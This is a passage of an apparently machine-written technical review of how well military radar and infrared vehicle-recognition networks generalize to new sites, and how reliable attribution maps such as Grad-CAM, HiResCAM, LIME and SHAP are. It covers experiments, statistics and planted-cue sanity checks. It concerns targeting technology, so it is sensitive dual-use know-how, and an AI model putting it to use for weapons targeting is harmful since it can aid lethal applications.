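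| ResNet18 | 90.6 | 16.1 | 18.1 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| HiViT | 86.8 | 15.8 | 13.9 | 17.8 | 3.8 |
| ViT | 76.4 | 12.9 | 11.6 | 15.3 | 2.0 |

(The site scores don't always average to the published total. LDSF's give about 31.3%, for instance.)

All ten networks failed badly, so the failure isn't limited to one design. Scores on the standard split also did little to predict which networks would fail least. The rank correlation between overall scores on the standard split and on the new scenes is 0.10, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. SARATR-X came first on the standard split and fifth on the new scenes. HDANet rose from fifth to first, possibly because it learns to outline the target as well as classify it. Shaya's target-only ConvNeXt, which uses a fixed square instead of a learned outline, did nearly as well as HDANet on the new scenes.

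The training recipe can matter as much as the network. On the same woodland chips, Liu and colleagues got 4.2% from a ConvNeXt and Shaya got 20.0%. They also disagree about whether SARATR-X or ConvNeXt performs better on new scenes. One group's ranking of architectures on this split therefore deserves little trust until someone repeats it with another recipe.

### Infrared and optical vehicles

Few tests on infrared or optical images of military vehicles seem to hold out a collection site from training. The closest recent tests hold out a whole dataset of ordinary vehicles, or images from a particular viewing distance.

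In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained infrared vehicle detectors on three drone datasets and tested them on two others. All vehicles counted as one class, so the detectors had to find vehicles but not identify their type. Scores are given as mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is lowered by both missed objects and false alarms. The detectors scored 50.8 on Kust4K, which has a similar viewpoint to the training data, and 25.6 on VTUAV. VTUAV's drones flew at 5 to 20 metres, compared with 40 to 120 metres in the training sets where the height is known, so the lower score reflects a new viewpoint as well as new places.

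Adding synthetic infrared images to the training data raised the scores to 60.1 and 38.4. But Eker and colleagues made those images from colour photographs in the training portions of the same two datasets, so the detectors had in effect already seen that kind of scene, and perhaps the same places. Only the lower scores, from training without the synthetic images, are held-out results.

Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025), in *YOLOatr*, trained a detector on US Army infrared videos of military and civilian vehicles driving in circles in a desert. The detector learned four vehicle types at distances of 1 to 2.5 kilometres. It scored 99.6 on other frames from those distances but 37.7 at 3 kilometres, where it scored 62.2 on the T72 tank and 16.3 on the pickup truck.

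The 99.6 figure is probably too high. A vehicle moving at 10 miles per hour, filmed at 30 frames per second, travels about 15 centimetres between frames. If the researchers split the videos frame by frame, nearly every test frame had an almost identical neighbour in the training set.

The fall at 3 kilometres is also larger than the change in size suggests. A vehicle there looks only 17% smaller than at 2.5 kilometres, and the training distances already covered a 2.5-fold range of sizes. Safdar and colleagues suggest changed clutter as another possible cause. If the camera stayed in place, a vehicle at a new distance was also on a new patch of desert, so the test may partly be a held-out-site test. Moving the camera while keeping the vehicle on the same ground would separate the effects of distance and background.

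### Which vehicle stands at which site

Comparing sites is simplest when every vehicle type appears at every site in similar numbers. A table of classes against sites, drawn up before the first flight, shows whether a collection will meet this condition. ATRNet-STAR doesn't:

| Scene | Role in scene change | Vehicle types | Chips | Chips per type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandstone | Training | 40 | 15,360 | 384 |
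| Bare soil | Training | 11 | 4,224 | 384 |
| City | Test | 40 | 41,901 | about 1,048 |
| Factory | Test | 40 | 31,843 | about 796 |
| Woodland | Test | 11 | 4,047 | about 368 |

The same 11 types appear on bare soil and in the woodland. The bare-soil chips give each of them twice as many training chips as any other type, which rewards a network for favouring them. A network can also use the bare soil itself to rule out the other 29 types, whatever the vehicle looks like.

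An experiment by Shaya with depression angles shows how much such gaps can lower accuracy. Thirty types had training chips at 15 and 60 degrees, and ten had them only at 15. Networks trained on this data correctly identified 9.0% of the ten types' chips at 60 degrees and labeled 89.5% as one of the other thirty types. Accuracy on the ten was 22.4% when no type had training chips at 60 degrees. Shaya suggests that the networks had learned to associate the look of 60-degree images with the thirty types seen at that angle. The same could happen with sites. A network that has seen only eleven types on bare soil may label any other vehicle there as one of those eleven.

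Shaya gives the chance level for the woodland as 9.1%, which is correct for a guesser who knows which 11 types are possible, or who always names one of them. A network that spreads its guesses evenly over 40 names would score 2.5%. The mask-position network's 9.0% on the woodland images probably comes from favouring the types with more training chips. The woodland's 20.0% on whole chips is not directly comparable with the factory's 23.9%, because the vehicles differ.

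Scoring every site on the same 11 types would fix this. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) handles a similar gap this way. It covers 15 types of military vehicle in ordinary photographs, but only seven of them also appear under camouflage, so the comparison uses 190 uncamouflaged test images of those seven.

The existing ATRNet-STAR chips allow a balanced test. Keeping only the band that all five sites share, and viewing directions at 30-degree steps, leaves up to 12 × 4 × 4 = 192 chips for each vehicle type at each site. That is enough for a set of 11 types at five sites (up to 10,560 chips), which is better for learning about sites, or a set of 40 types at three sites (up to 23,040 chips), which is better for learning about vehicles. In either set, each site can be used in turn for testing, with the others used for training.

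A complete woodland collection would have 4,224 chips and a complete city collection 46,080, but 4% of the first and 9% of the second are missing, probably not at random. Liu and colleagues say they couldn't label some vehicles because other objects hid too much of them. If that explains the missing chips, the test set leaves out some of the hardest cases.

A new collection can also break the link between vehicle and ground within each site. The team parks each vehicle in several spots and puts several vehicle types on each spot, so that a patch of grass no longer identifies one type. This takes time, which Liu and colleagues say kept them from moving their vehicles often.

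### Many chips, three sites

For a score p on n independent chips, the binomial standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.15 percentage points for p = 0.228 and n = 77,791. This understates the uncertainty about scores at new sites, which are what a user wants to know about, because the chips come from three sites whose scores range from 20.0% to 23.9%. Even repeating the training with a different seed moved the overall score by about 0.8 points.

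Treating each site as one observation gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty. The three whole-chip scores have a mean of 22.0% and a standard deviation of 1.96 points, so the standard error of the mean is 1.96/√3 = 1.13 points. About 1,350 independent chips would give the same standard error. But with only three observations, a 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors to either side of the mean, from about 17% to 27%. The interval for the score at a single new site is wider, from about 12% to 32%.

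Dropping the woodland because of its 11 types leaves two sites, which raises the multiplier to 12.7 and gives an interval of 12% to 34% for the mean. These intervals also assume that the sites are a random sample from a bell-shaped distribution, and three sites are too few to check this. Liu and colleagues chose these scenes for their difficulty, whereas Beery and colleagues drew their test cameras at random.

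Comparing two inputs at the same site is more informative, because part of the site's difficulty affects both. Removing the outer ground gained 8.6, 8.0 and 3.9 points at the three sites. The mean gain was 6.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 13.2, so the gain is probably real but its size is very uncertain. If the tester looks only at the direction of the change, three sites are too few, because all three would change in the same direction by chance one time in four. With six sites, that probability falls to about 3%.

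None of these intervals accounts for the choice of training sites. Every network in the comparison was trained on the same sandstone and bare-soil scenes, and another pair might have given quite different scores. Rotating the sites through training and testing would give some idea of that variation, which more chips from the same five sites can't do.

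## Saliency and Grad-CAM maps of target recognizers

An attribution map estimates how much each part of a chip contributed to the recognizer's answer, and testers usually view it as a coloured overlay. Making one requires only a trained model and a single chip, with no outlines, pasted backgrounds or second collection site. But of two studies that used such maps on MSTAR, one found that a network relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles, while the other found that clutter played no role. The way the maps work partly explains how the studies could disagree.

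### Gradient saliency

A saliency map shows, for each pixel, how much the score for a class would change if that pixel changed slightly. Let f(X) be the network's score for the class on chip X, before the network converts its scores to probabilities.

1. Run the chip through the network and choose a class, normally the one the network picked.
2. Compute the derivative of f with respect to every pixel by backpropagation, the procedure that also supplies gradients during training. The network's weights stay fixed.
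3. Take the absolute value, so that pixel i gets |∂f/∂Xᵢ|.

Saliency measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, which isn't the same as how much the pixel contributes to the score. Suppose the score is 2 × (pixel 1) + 5 × (pixel 2), and the pixels have values 10 and 0. Pixel 1 contributes 20 and pixel 2 contributes nothing, but their saliencies are 2 and 5.

Input×Gradient multiplies each gradient by its pixel's value, which gives the right answer of 20 and 0 here. Integrated gradients extends the idea to networks that aren't linear. It averages each pixel's gradient along a straight path from a baseline image to the chip, then multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's values in the two images. The contributions add up to the difference between the chip's score and the baseline's.

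The usual baseline is a black image, which is a problem for radar because a shadow's black pixels don't differ from it. The shadow therefore gets no credit, even if the network relies on its outline. Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, warn about this and recommend studying shadows with plain saliency, Input×Gradient, and deconvolution (which runs the network's filters in reverse) instead. Input×Gradient seems a poor choice, because a shadow pixel near zero also gives a product near zero. It would work only if preprocessing had shifted black away from zero.

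### Grad-CAM

Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping (Grad-CAM) usually works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer outputs a stack of small grids called channels, each showing how strongly one learned pattern appears in each cell. Let Aᵏᵢⱼ be the activation of channel k in cell (i, j), Z the number of cells in a channel, and y the score for the chosen class.

1. Run the chip through the network and keep the activations.
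2. Backpropagate from y to this layer to get the gradients gᵏᵢⱼ = ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
3. Average each channel's gradients over all its cells: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ gᵏᵢⱼ.
4. Add up the channels with these weights and set negative totals to zero: Lᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏᵢⱼ).
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the chip and lay it on top.

The trouble comes from step 3, which gives a channel the same weight everywhere. A network may treat a pattern as evidence for a class in one place and as evidence against it in another. Take one channel with two cells, one on the target and one on the background:

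| | Target cell | Background cell |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | −1 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM: average gradient × activation | 1 | 1 |
| Own gradient × activation | −1 | 3 |

If the score is a weighted sum of the two activations, the last row gives their exact contributions. The background raised the score and the target lowered it. But Grad-CAM weights both cells by the average gradient, (−1 + 3)/2 = 1, so it marks them equally.

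Rachel Draelos and Lawrence Carin proposed a correction called HiResCAM. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

Hᵢⱼ = Σₖ gᵏᵢⱼAᵏᵢⱼ.

In the example this gives −1 and 3. *Seg-XRes-CAM* (2023), a paper on explaining image segmentation, describes HiResCAM as an alternative to Grad-CAM that provides location-aware explanations.

Whether the correction matters depends on what follows the last convolutional layer:

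- **Global average pooling, then one linear layer.** ResNet and EfficientNet have this design. The score is y = Σₖ wₖ(1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ + b, so every cell of channel k has the same gradient, wₖ/Z, and averaging changes nothing. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree, and both are exact until negative values become zero.
- **One linear layer with a separate weight for each cell.** HiResCAM is exact here, but Grad-CAM can put the credit in the wrong place.
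- **Several fully connected layers.** AlexNet and VGG16 have these. Neither method is exact in general, because the gradients describe the network's behaviour only near this particular chip. HiResCAM at least keeps each gradient in its own cell.

ConvNeXt also pools, but it normalizes the pooled values before its last layer. The two maps therefore agree without being exact.

### Sixteen cells for a whole chip

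"Exact" here refers to cells of the last layer, which can each cover a large area of the image. A network with a total stride of 32 has one cell for each 32-by-32-pixel block, so a 128-pixel chip becomes a 4-by-4 map. A 45-pixel vehicle, the median in ATRNet-STAR, spans about one and a half cells.

*Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2024) compares variants of ResNet-18 on 128-pixel MSTAR chips, partly by discussing Grad-CAM maps of sample images. A standard ResNet-18 has a stride of 32, so if the maps came from its last layer, each was a 4×4 grid of only sixteen numbers.

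In MSTAR, the vehicle is at the center of the chip, where four cells of the map meet. A vehicle 40 pixels across fills 39% of those four cells, and the rest is shadow and ground. A map that highlights all four can't distinguish the vehicle from the grass next to it. Enlarging the map blurs the cells into a smooth blob over the middle of the chip, which looks as if the network had found the vehicle.

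Each cell also receives information from well outside its own 32 pixels, because every convolution and pooling step draws on neighbouring cells. In VGG16, a cell of the final 4 by 4 grid can depend on an area 212 pixels wide, which is wider than the whole chip. Nearby pixels usually have more influence, but a bright central cell can still carry information about grass near the edge. HiResCAM has the same problem, since it divides the score among the cells without tracing what went into them.

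Enlarging the chips makes each cell cover a smaller part of the image. At 224 pixels, the size Shaya used, the map has 7 by 7 cells, and a vehicle that spanned 45 pixels in the original chip spans about two and a half cells. Taking the map from an earlier layer also gives smaller cells, but more of the network then lies between the map and the score, so the map is no longer guaranteed to be exact.

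The choice of layer can change the conclusion too. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of Deep Networks for SAR Target Recognition via Class Activation Mapping*, made maps at five depths of VGG16. The highlighted areas went from scattered spots in early layers to compact regions in later ones. At the last two depths, two established methods highlighted the background and the edges of the image, while the paper's own method stayed closer to the target. All these maps describe the same network, so anyone publishing a map needs to name the layer and method used.

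### LIME and SHAP

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) divides the chip into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies of the chip with random sets of patches hidden, runs the network on each copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the network's score based on which patches are visible. The fit gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each patch's coefficient becomes its value on the map. The linear model approximates the network only for images close to that chip, so LIME has to fit a new one for each chip.

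Mandeep, Pannu and Malhi (2020), in *Deep learning-based explainable target classification for synthetic aperture radar images*, used LIME to outline the patches important to a network that scored 98.78% on eight MSTAR classes. Their preprocessing may have added a shortcut that such outlines can't reveal. The original chips ranged from 54 to 198 pixels wide depending on the class, and they resized every chip to 200. A network could therefore recognize some classes by how much their chips had been stretched. Stretching affects the whole chip, so hiding a few patches leaves the clue visible in the rest.

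SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) applies the Shapley value, which the masking tests used for three regions, to many small pieces of the chip. Its KernelSHAP version fits a linear model much as LIME does:

g(z) = φ₀ + Σₖ φₖzₖ,

where zₖ is 1 if piece k is visible and 0 if it isn't. With M pieces, of which s are visible, a copy gets the weight (M − 1)/[C(M, s) · s · (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s pieces from M. With these weights, the coefficients φₖ are the Shapley values. Three regions have only 8 combinations, but 100 pieces have about 10³⁰, so the software tests a sample and the map is an estimate. Bauer and colleagues got noisy KernelSHAP maps on radar chips and attribute this to square pieces that covered parts of both vehicle and ground. Another version, GradientSHAP, averages integrated gradients over several baselines, so "SHAP" alone doesn't identify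 the calculation.

LIME and KernelSHAP both have to put something in the holes, so they share the fill problems of test-time masking.

### Two conflicting studies of MSTAR

Heiligers and Huizing published their study at a radar conference in 2018. According to Shaya, their convolutional network scored 97.6%, and they concluded from its Grad-CAM maps that it depended on clutter to recognize six of the ten vehicles. Mandeep and colleagues report that the network has four convolutional layers, two max-pooling layers and one fully connected layer.

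*Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022), a conference paper in the repository of Germany's Fraunhofer research organization, concludes that a network trained on MSTAR classifies "only based on target information". Its abstract names the three map methods but not the network, the preprocessing, the layer or the number of chips. Any of these could have affected the result, but not all could explain a finding that clutter plays no role.

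Every ordinary network that Li and colleagues or Peng and colleagues tested relied substantially on clutter, though the degree varied. A different architecture could easily explain why a network relies on clutter less, but it would have to be unlike any of these to explain why a network doesn't rely on clutter at all.

If the 2022 network trained on vehicles cut out along their outlines, it had no clutter to use, and the two studies don't conflict. Cropping the chips isn't enough to prevent a network from using clutter. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) reports that three networks with different input sizes all overfitted to the clutter around the target. Image format also matters. Li and colleagues found that the contrast enhancement in MSTAR's official conversion tool reduced A-ConvNet's overfitting to clutter but, again, did not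 eliminate it.

A Grad-CAM map from a layer with a 4 by 4 grid could make a network that uses the grass beside the vehicle appear to use only the vehicle. Heiligers and Huizing's maps were probably finer. If each of their pooling layers halved the grid's width and height and the convolutions left it unchanged, the map of a 128-pixel chip would have 32 by 32 cells.

The averaging in Grad-CAM casts some doubt on the 2018 result. The network has a single fully connected layer with a separate weight for each cell, and with this design Grad-CAM can misplace credit while HiResCAM is exact. The true number of clutter-reliant classes could therefore be higher or lower than six. Running HiResCAM on the same network would settle this with almost no extra work.

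Belloni and colleagues' network recognized the ZSU234 from the target alone and the BTR70 mostly from clutter, so a paper that displayed only the ZSU234 would give the wrong impression. If a network relies on clutter for six of ten classes, a class picked at random has a 40% chance of being one of the other four. If three different classes are picked, the chance that all of them are among those four is about 3%. But authors rarely pick their illustrations at random. *Perspective on Explainable SAR Target Recognition* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows a Grad-CAM map of one T72 chip on which the background matters as well as the tank. The map comes from a simple network that scored 93.8%, and one chip can't show how common this reliance on background is.

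A map's colour scale could mislead even a careful reader with thousands of chips. Suppose a map divides the credit equally between a 40 by 40 pixel vehicle and the rest of a 128 by 128 pixel chip. The vehicle has 1,600 pixels and the rest has 14,784, so a pixel outside the vehicle gets, on average, only about 11% as much credit as a vehicle pixel. On a scale that runs up to the brightest value, the ground looks almost dark although it accounts for half the total. Evidence spread through the texture of a field is especially easy to overlook.

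Using three methods adds less support to the 2022 study's findings than it seems to. LIME and KernelSHAP both hide patches of the image and fit a linear model, so they can fail in the same way. A reader judging any of the three maps by eye can also overlook faint evidence.

The rest of the evidence on MSTAR favours the 2018 finding that networks often use clutter, though not necessarily the exact count it reported. Heiligers and Huizing's other results suggest that networks had little need for clutter, since the score on segmented targets was 97.2%, only 0.4 points below the score on whole chips.

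### Maps designed for radar

Most map methods come from work on photographs, and on radar chips they often highlight large, vague regions. Several groups have developed methods that draw tighter maps, but these don't necessarily show more accurately which parts of the image the recognizer uses.

Self-Matching CAM shrinks the chip to the size of the feature maps and multiplies the two together. Cui and colleagues object that shrinking the chip may lose small targets. The multiplication is a more serious problem for detecting a background shortcut, because the vehicle is the brightest thing in the chip. If the network gives every location equal importance and the vehicle is 12 decibels (about four times) brighter than everything else, a 40-pixel vehicle covering 10% of the chip would get 30% of the map's total, so it would stand out even though the network had no preference for it.

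Its developers tested the method with AlexNet on 2,636 MSTAR chips. Hiding the highlighted region greatly reduced the network's confidence, and keeping only that region reduced it less than with the other methods they tried. They took this as evidence that the map locates the target precisely. Yet they also found that the original network couldn't classify the masked chips from any method, and suggested that it had learned coincidental features unrelated to the target. If they are right, a map that neatly outlines the target is a wrong map of that network. (The network may also have failed simply because it had never seen masked chips.)

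Cui and colleagues' own method, SCC-CAM, gets its channel weights by adding noise:

1. Add noise from a Rayleigh distribution, a common model of clutter brightness, and increase it until the network changes its answer.
2. For each channel, compute the relative change in activation, (before − after)/before.
3. Rescale these changes to run from 0 to 1 across the channels.
4. Use them as weights in a sum of the original feature maps.

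These weights don't depend on how the later layers use a channel. A channel can change a lot under noise but have little effect on the class in question. Each channel also has a single weight for all locations, so the problem in the two-cell example remains. Rescaling to between 0 and 1 removes negative weights. To justify adding the noise instead of multiplying by it, the paper claims that a sum of Rayleigh values is also Rayleigh, which is false.

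To test the maps, Cui and colleagues kept only the region that each map highlighted, set everything else to zero, and measured how much confidence the network lost. The table gives the average loss on MSTAR as a percentage of the original confidence. Grad-CAM++ is a version of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients unevenly before averaging. Score-CAM weights each channel by how the network scores a chip masked with that channel's map.

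| Network | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM | SCC-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 59.6 | 59.0 | 57.2 |
| ResNet18 | 60.5 | 55.9 | 52.8 |
| Small custom network | 46.0 | 43.3 | 42.1 |

SCC-CAM did best in every row, in one case by nearly 8 points. Still, the network kept only about half of its confidence when everything outside the regions SCC-CAM marked as important was blacked out. The test can't show whether the network used much of what was in the blacked-out areas or the black fill itself lowered its confidence.

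A larger region retains more confidence because it hides less of the chip, so Cui and colleagues also multiply the loss in confidence by the region's share of the chip. Lower is better on this measure too, and SCC-CAM again did best. But the measure favors small regions too strongly. A map that highlighted one pixel and lost all the confidence would score 100% × 1/16,384, or 0.006%, far better than any real map in the paper.

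They also retrained the networks on the regions that SCC-CAM selected and tested them on unaltered chips. Accuracy was between 76.0% and 81.2%, compared with 95.6% to 98.3% after ordinary training. The regions therefore contain a good deal of class information, but so does MSTAR's clutter. In these tests "target" means whatever the map highlighted, so a good result doesn't show that the network looked at the vehicle.

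### Putting a number on the map

A tester who has outlines can replace visual judgement with the share of the map's total that falls inside the target:

mass in mask = (sum of map values inside the target) / (sum of all map values).

Computing the same share for the shadow and the clutter shows how much of the total each region received. In the example with credit divided equally between vehicle and surroundings, the mass in the mask is 50%, a split that the colours did not show.

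Not every localization score would reveal it. Bauer and colleagues use several, including:

- **Relevance rank accuracy.** If the target has n pixels, this is the fraction of the map's n highest pixels that lie on the target.
- **Area under the curve (AUC).** This is the probability that a random target pixel has a higher value than a random pixel elsewhere.
- **Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS).** The tester rescales the map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then averages it over the target.

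The equal-credit map scores 100%, 1.0 and 3.04 on these measures, the same as a map that gives the surroundings no credit. Rank accuracy and AUC depend only on how the pixels are ranked, and rescaling removes the difference in contrast that would give the two maps different NSS scores. The mass in the mask is therefore the better measure for evidence that is faint but widespread.

Bauer and colleagues applied these scores to the target and the shadow. They trained six networks on simulated radar chips from the SAMPLE dataset and tested them on measured chips, with accuracy between 87% and 94%. VGG16's maps had a nearly perfect AUC for the target and clearly highlighted it more than the shadow. The difference was less clear in the maps of MnasNet, a much smaller network. The scores are useful for comparing target with shadow, but a near-perfect AUC doesn't rule out reliance on clutter.

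Interpreting the mass in the mask also requires reference points. On a 128-pixel chip with a 40-pixel vehicle, a uniform map scores 9.8%, the vehicle's share of the area. A 4 by 4 map can't score above 39%, because the vehicle covers at most 39% of any cell. Smoothing the map during enlargement changes this limit only slightly. A score of 30% is therefore 69% of the way from the uniform score to the maximum, even though it sounds poor. Published scores from maps of different resolution aren't comparable without these two reference points.

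The share of mass on the target also depends on how the tester treats negative values. In the two-cell example, Grad-CAM puts 50% of the mass on the target. HiResCAM puts 0% there if the tester sets negative values to zero and 25% if the tester uses absolute values. The tester can avoid this choice by reporting positive and negative mass separately.

The vehicles in MSTAR are centred, so any method that tends to highlight the middle of the image will score well. In ATRNet-STAR they are off-centre, and the tester can score each map against its own mask and then against the mask from another chip. If the two scores are similar, the map isn't following the vehicle. As in the other tests, the mask should include the shadow and the corner echoes.

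A region can have a large share of a map's mass without affecting the decision. If the ground raises the scores of all ten classes equally, it will appear on every class's map but won't change which class scores highest. The tester can remove this effect by mapping the difference between the top two class scores. For HiResCAM, the tester subtracts the second class's map from the first's before setting negative values to zero. This difference is also worth mapping for wrong answers because, as Bauer and colleagues note, their maps can look much like those of right answers.

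Finally, a number calculated from a map can't be more reliable than the map. Bauer and colleagues checked whether hiding the pixels that a map rated highly changed the network's score more than hiding other pixels. Plain saliency did poorly on all six networks. Deconvolution seemed to work only for the two EfficientNets, whereas making maps by hiding small blocks one at a time worked for all six. Most methods did badly on MnasNet, but Input×Gradient did much better. A method that works for one recognizer may therefore work poorly on another, so a tester needs to check it on the network being tested.

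## Checking a diagnostic on models whose flaw is known

A diagnostic's map of an ordinary recognizer can't be checked, because nobody knows how much that recognizer really relies on the background. Researchers therefore build models whose reliance is known. They train one model on images with a planted cue, a background signal that reveals the class, and another on images in which the same signal carries no information. After confirming that only the first model uses the cue, they run the diagnostic on both. The diagnostic is wrong if it fails to flag the first model or raises a false alarm on the second.

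### Planting a cue in target chips

Brighter clutter behind one vehicle type is an easy cue to plant. A tester could do it with MSTAR as follows:

1. Break the link between clutter and class that MSTAR already has, by pasting every vehicle onto ground drawn at random from one neutral pool. Otherwise the "clean" network will rely on clutter too.
2. For the cue set, multiply the clutter pixels of every T72 chip by 1.41 (3 decibels), leaving target and shadow alone. This has to happen in the raw radar data, because conversion to display images would change the vehicle as well.
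3. For the clean set, brighten the same number of chips, chosen at random from all ten classes. Both networks then get used to bright clutter, and only its link with the T72 differs.
4. Train several networks on each set.
5. Confirm which networks use the cue.
6. Run the diagnostic on all of them, without telling whoever reads the results which is which.

For step 5, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a spurious score. Let j be the class that the cue points to. The score is

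P(the model answers j once the cue is added | it did not answer j before).

Here that means brightening the ground behind the other nine vehicles and counting how many the model then classifies as T72s. They call a model cue-reliant if its score is above 0.85, and normal if its score is below 0.1 for every class and cue tested. Models in between belong to neither group.

A network may also ignore a planted cue because it can classify the vehicle without it. To prevent this, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, first change some of the labels at random. With two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then plant the cue according to the new labels. A network that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5, the original image content doesn't help predict the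 new label, and such a network would reach 60% on 200 test chips only about three times in a thousand. A network that scores 95% must therefore be using the cue.

They also warn about where the cue is. If one class has brighter clutter, the network can recognize the other class by its ordinary clutter, so a map that marks the ground is correct for both. In radar, the network may also compare the clutter's brightness with the target's, and then a map that assigns some importance to the vehicle would be right. A planted change of texture, at the same average brightness, would be easier to score.

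Testers need several networks in each set because a single pair gives little information about how often the diagnostic is wrong. If a diagnostic raises no false alarms on five clean networks, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

### Maps of a network with random weights

The most basic known flaw is that a network has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made saliency maps for a trained network, then replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, making new maps at each stage. A map that hardly changes can't be showing what the network learned. In a second check, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the training set, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the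 correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backprop lets only positive gradients through on the way back to the pixels, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map. The maps from both failed methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that doesn't use a network.

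The signs of the values from integrated gradients and Input×Gradient changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a person could still make out the bird in the picture after several more stages of randomization. Both methods multiply the gradients by the pixel values, so the picture stays visible whatever the gradients are. An MSTAR chip shows a bright vehicle on darker ground, so either method would probably outline the vehicle even for an untrained network.

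Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues later repeated the weight check on VGG16 with more methods in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). The maps from some methods, including deconvolution, didn't respond to the weights of the higher layers. Bauer and colleagues recommend deconvolution for studying radar shadows, but it would be worth running this check before following that advice.

Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a map can depend on the weights and still credit the wrong parts of the image. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the checks and again found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified respond to the weights. But it also reports that the outcome can depend on how the weights are randomized, and it suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth and its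 gradients noisier. If that suggestion is right, some maps change because noise swamps them, which is poor evidence that they were accurate before.

Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure. One measure in the 2018 paper is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and is 1 when they are identical. For the large photo network, Grad-CAM had among the highest SSIM scores, along with the two methods that failed. This may be a fault of the measure, because Grad-CAM's maps are smooth, coarse blobs, which tend to resemble each other. Even so, Grad-CAM's pass is less certain than people who cite it usually assume.

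*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight-randomization check to a vision transformer that produces its own patch-by-patch map. Randomizing the weights changed the map a great deal, which rules out the edge-detector failure for this one design.

### Planted objects and backgrounds

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) made 100,000 images by pasting ten kinds of objects at random positions onto ten kinds of scenes. Every kind of object appeared in every kind of scene. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, then confirmed what each relied on by removing the object or the scene. The table gives accuracy in percent. Random guessing would score 10%.

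| Network trained to name | Whole image | Object removed | Scene replaced by grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object | 91.1 | 9.7 | 93.1 |
| The scene | 94.0 | 95.5 | 9.8 |

The ground truth here is very clear. A good map should assign much more importance to the object in the first network than in the second. Grad-CAM showed the largest difference between the two networks of all the map methods, while Guided Backprop produced nearly the same map for both.

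In a graded version, they varied how many of the ten scene types had a dog in every image and trained a new scene network for each setting. When only the bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. The loss stayed between 14 and 21 points with dogs in up to six scene types, and was close to zero with seven or more. A cue that several classes share can therefore still be a strong shortcut, which matters for a collection in which three or four vehicles were imaged in turn on the same patch of grass. The importance Grad-CAM assigned to the dog closely tracked these losses.

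Yang and Kim also measured false alarms directly. They adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it barely changed the scene network's output, then checked whether the maps still marked it. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and plain gradients assigned noticeably more importance to that region in over 80% of images. Plain gradients had few false alarms, but their maps also differed little between the object network and the scene network.

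This is the best evidence in Grad-CAM's favour, but it comes from easy conditions. The pasted objects were between a third and a half the size of the scene, whereas a vehicle in a radar chip may span only one or two cells of Grad-CAM's map. The test also used ResNet-50, a design in which Grad-CAM's averaging does no harm.

In a 2020 experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained a small network to tell birds from dogs by their backgrounds. Every bird appeared against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network scored 97% on skies and forests with no animal in them. They then used SSIM to compare the maps from fifteen attribution methods with two masks showing what a correct map should highlight. The first mask spread all the credit evenly over the background. The second weighted the background by the map the same method produced for the background without the animal.

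All fifteen methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on the weighted mask, and the paper concludes that maps can reveal a background cue. However, that mask is partly circular, since it uses a method's own output as the standard. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients of many noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients, scored highest on the weighted mask (0.89 and 0.98) but lowest on the even mask (0.06 and 0.08).

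Zhou and colleagues object to the ground truth. They trained a network on the same data and found that it scored high on the background alone and also on the animals alone. A network like that could be using either, so a map that marks the dog isn't necessarily wrong. Similarly, a clutter-only score doesn't establish whether a network given the whole chip relies on the clutter.

Their own experiment avoids this problem by shuffling the labels. They trained 100 networks, each on two similar species of bird, with one of five artefacts added to one class: a blur, a change of brightness, a shift of hue, pixel noise or a watermark. Because the labels were shuffled, the seventy networks that scored above 95% must have relied on the artefact. For each map, they computed the share of its total inside the region the artefact could alter. This share, which is the same measure as the mass in the mask,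 should have been close to 100%.

None of the five methods, which included Grad-CAM and LIME, managed that consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. A map of random values would score 40%, so SHAP got about halfway from random to perfect. The methods also differed in which artefacts they found.

### When the reader doesn't know the cue

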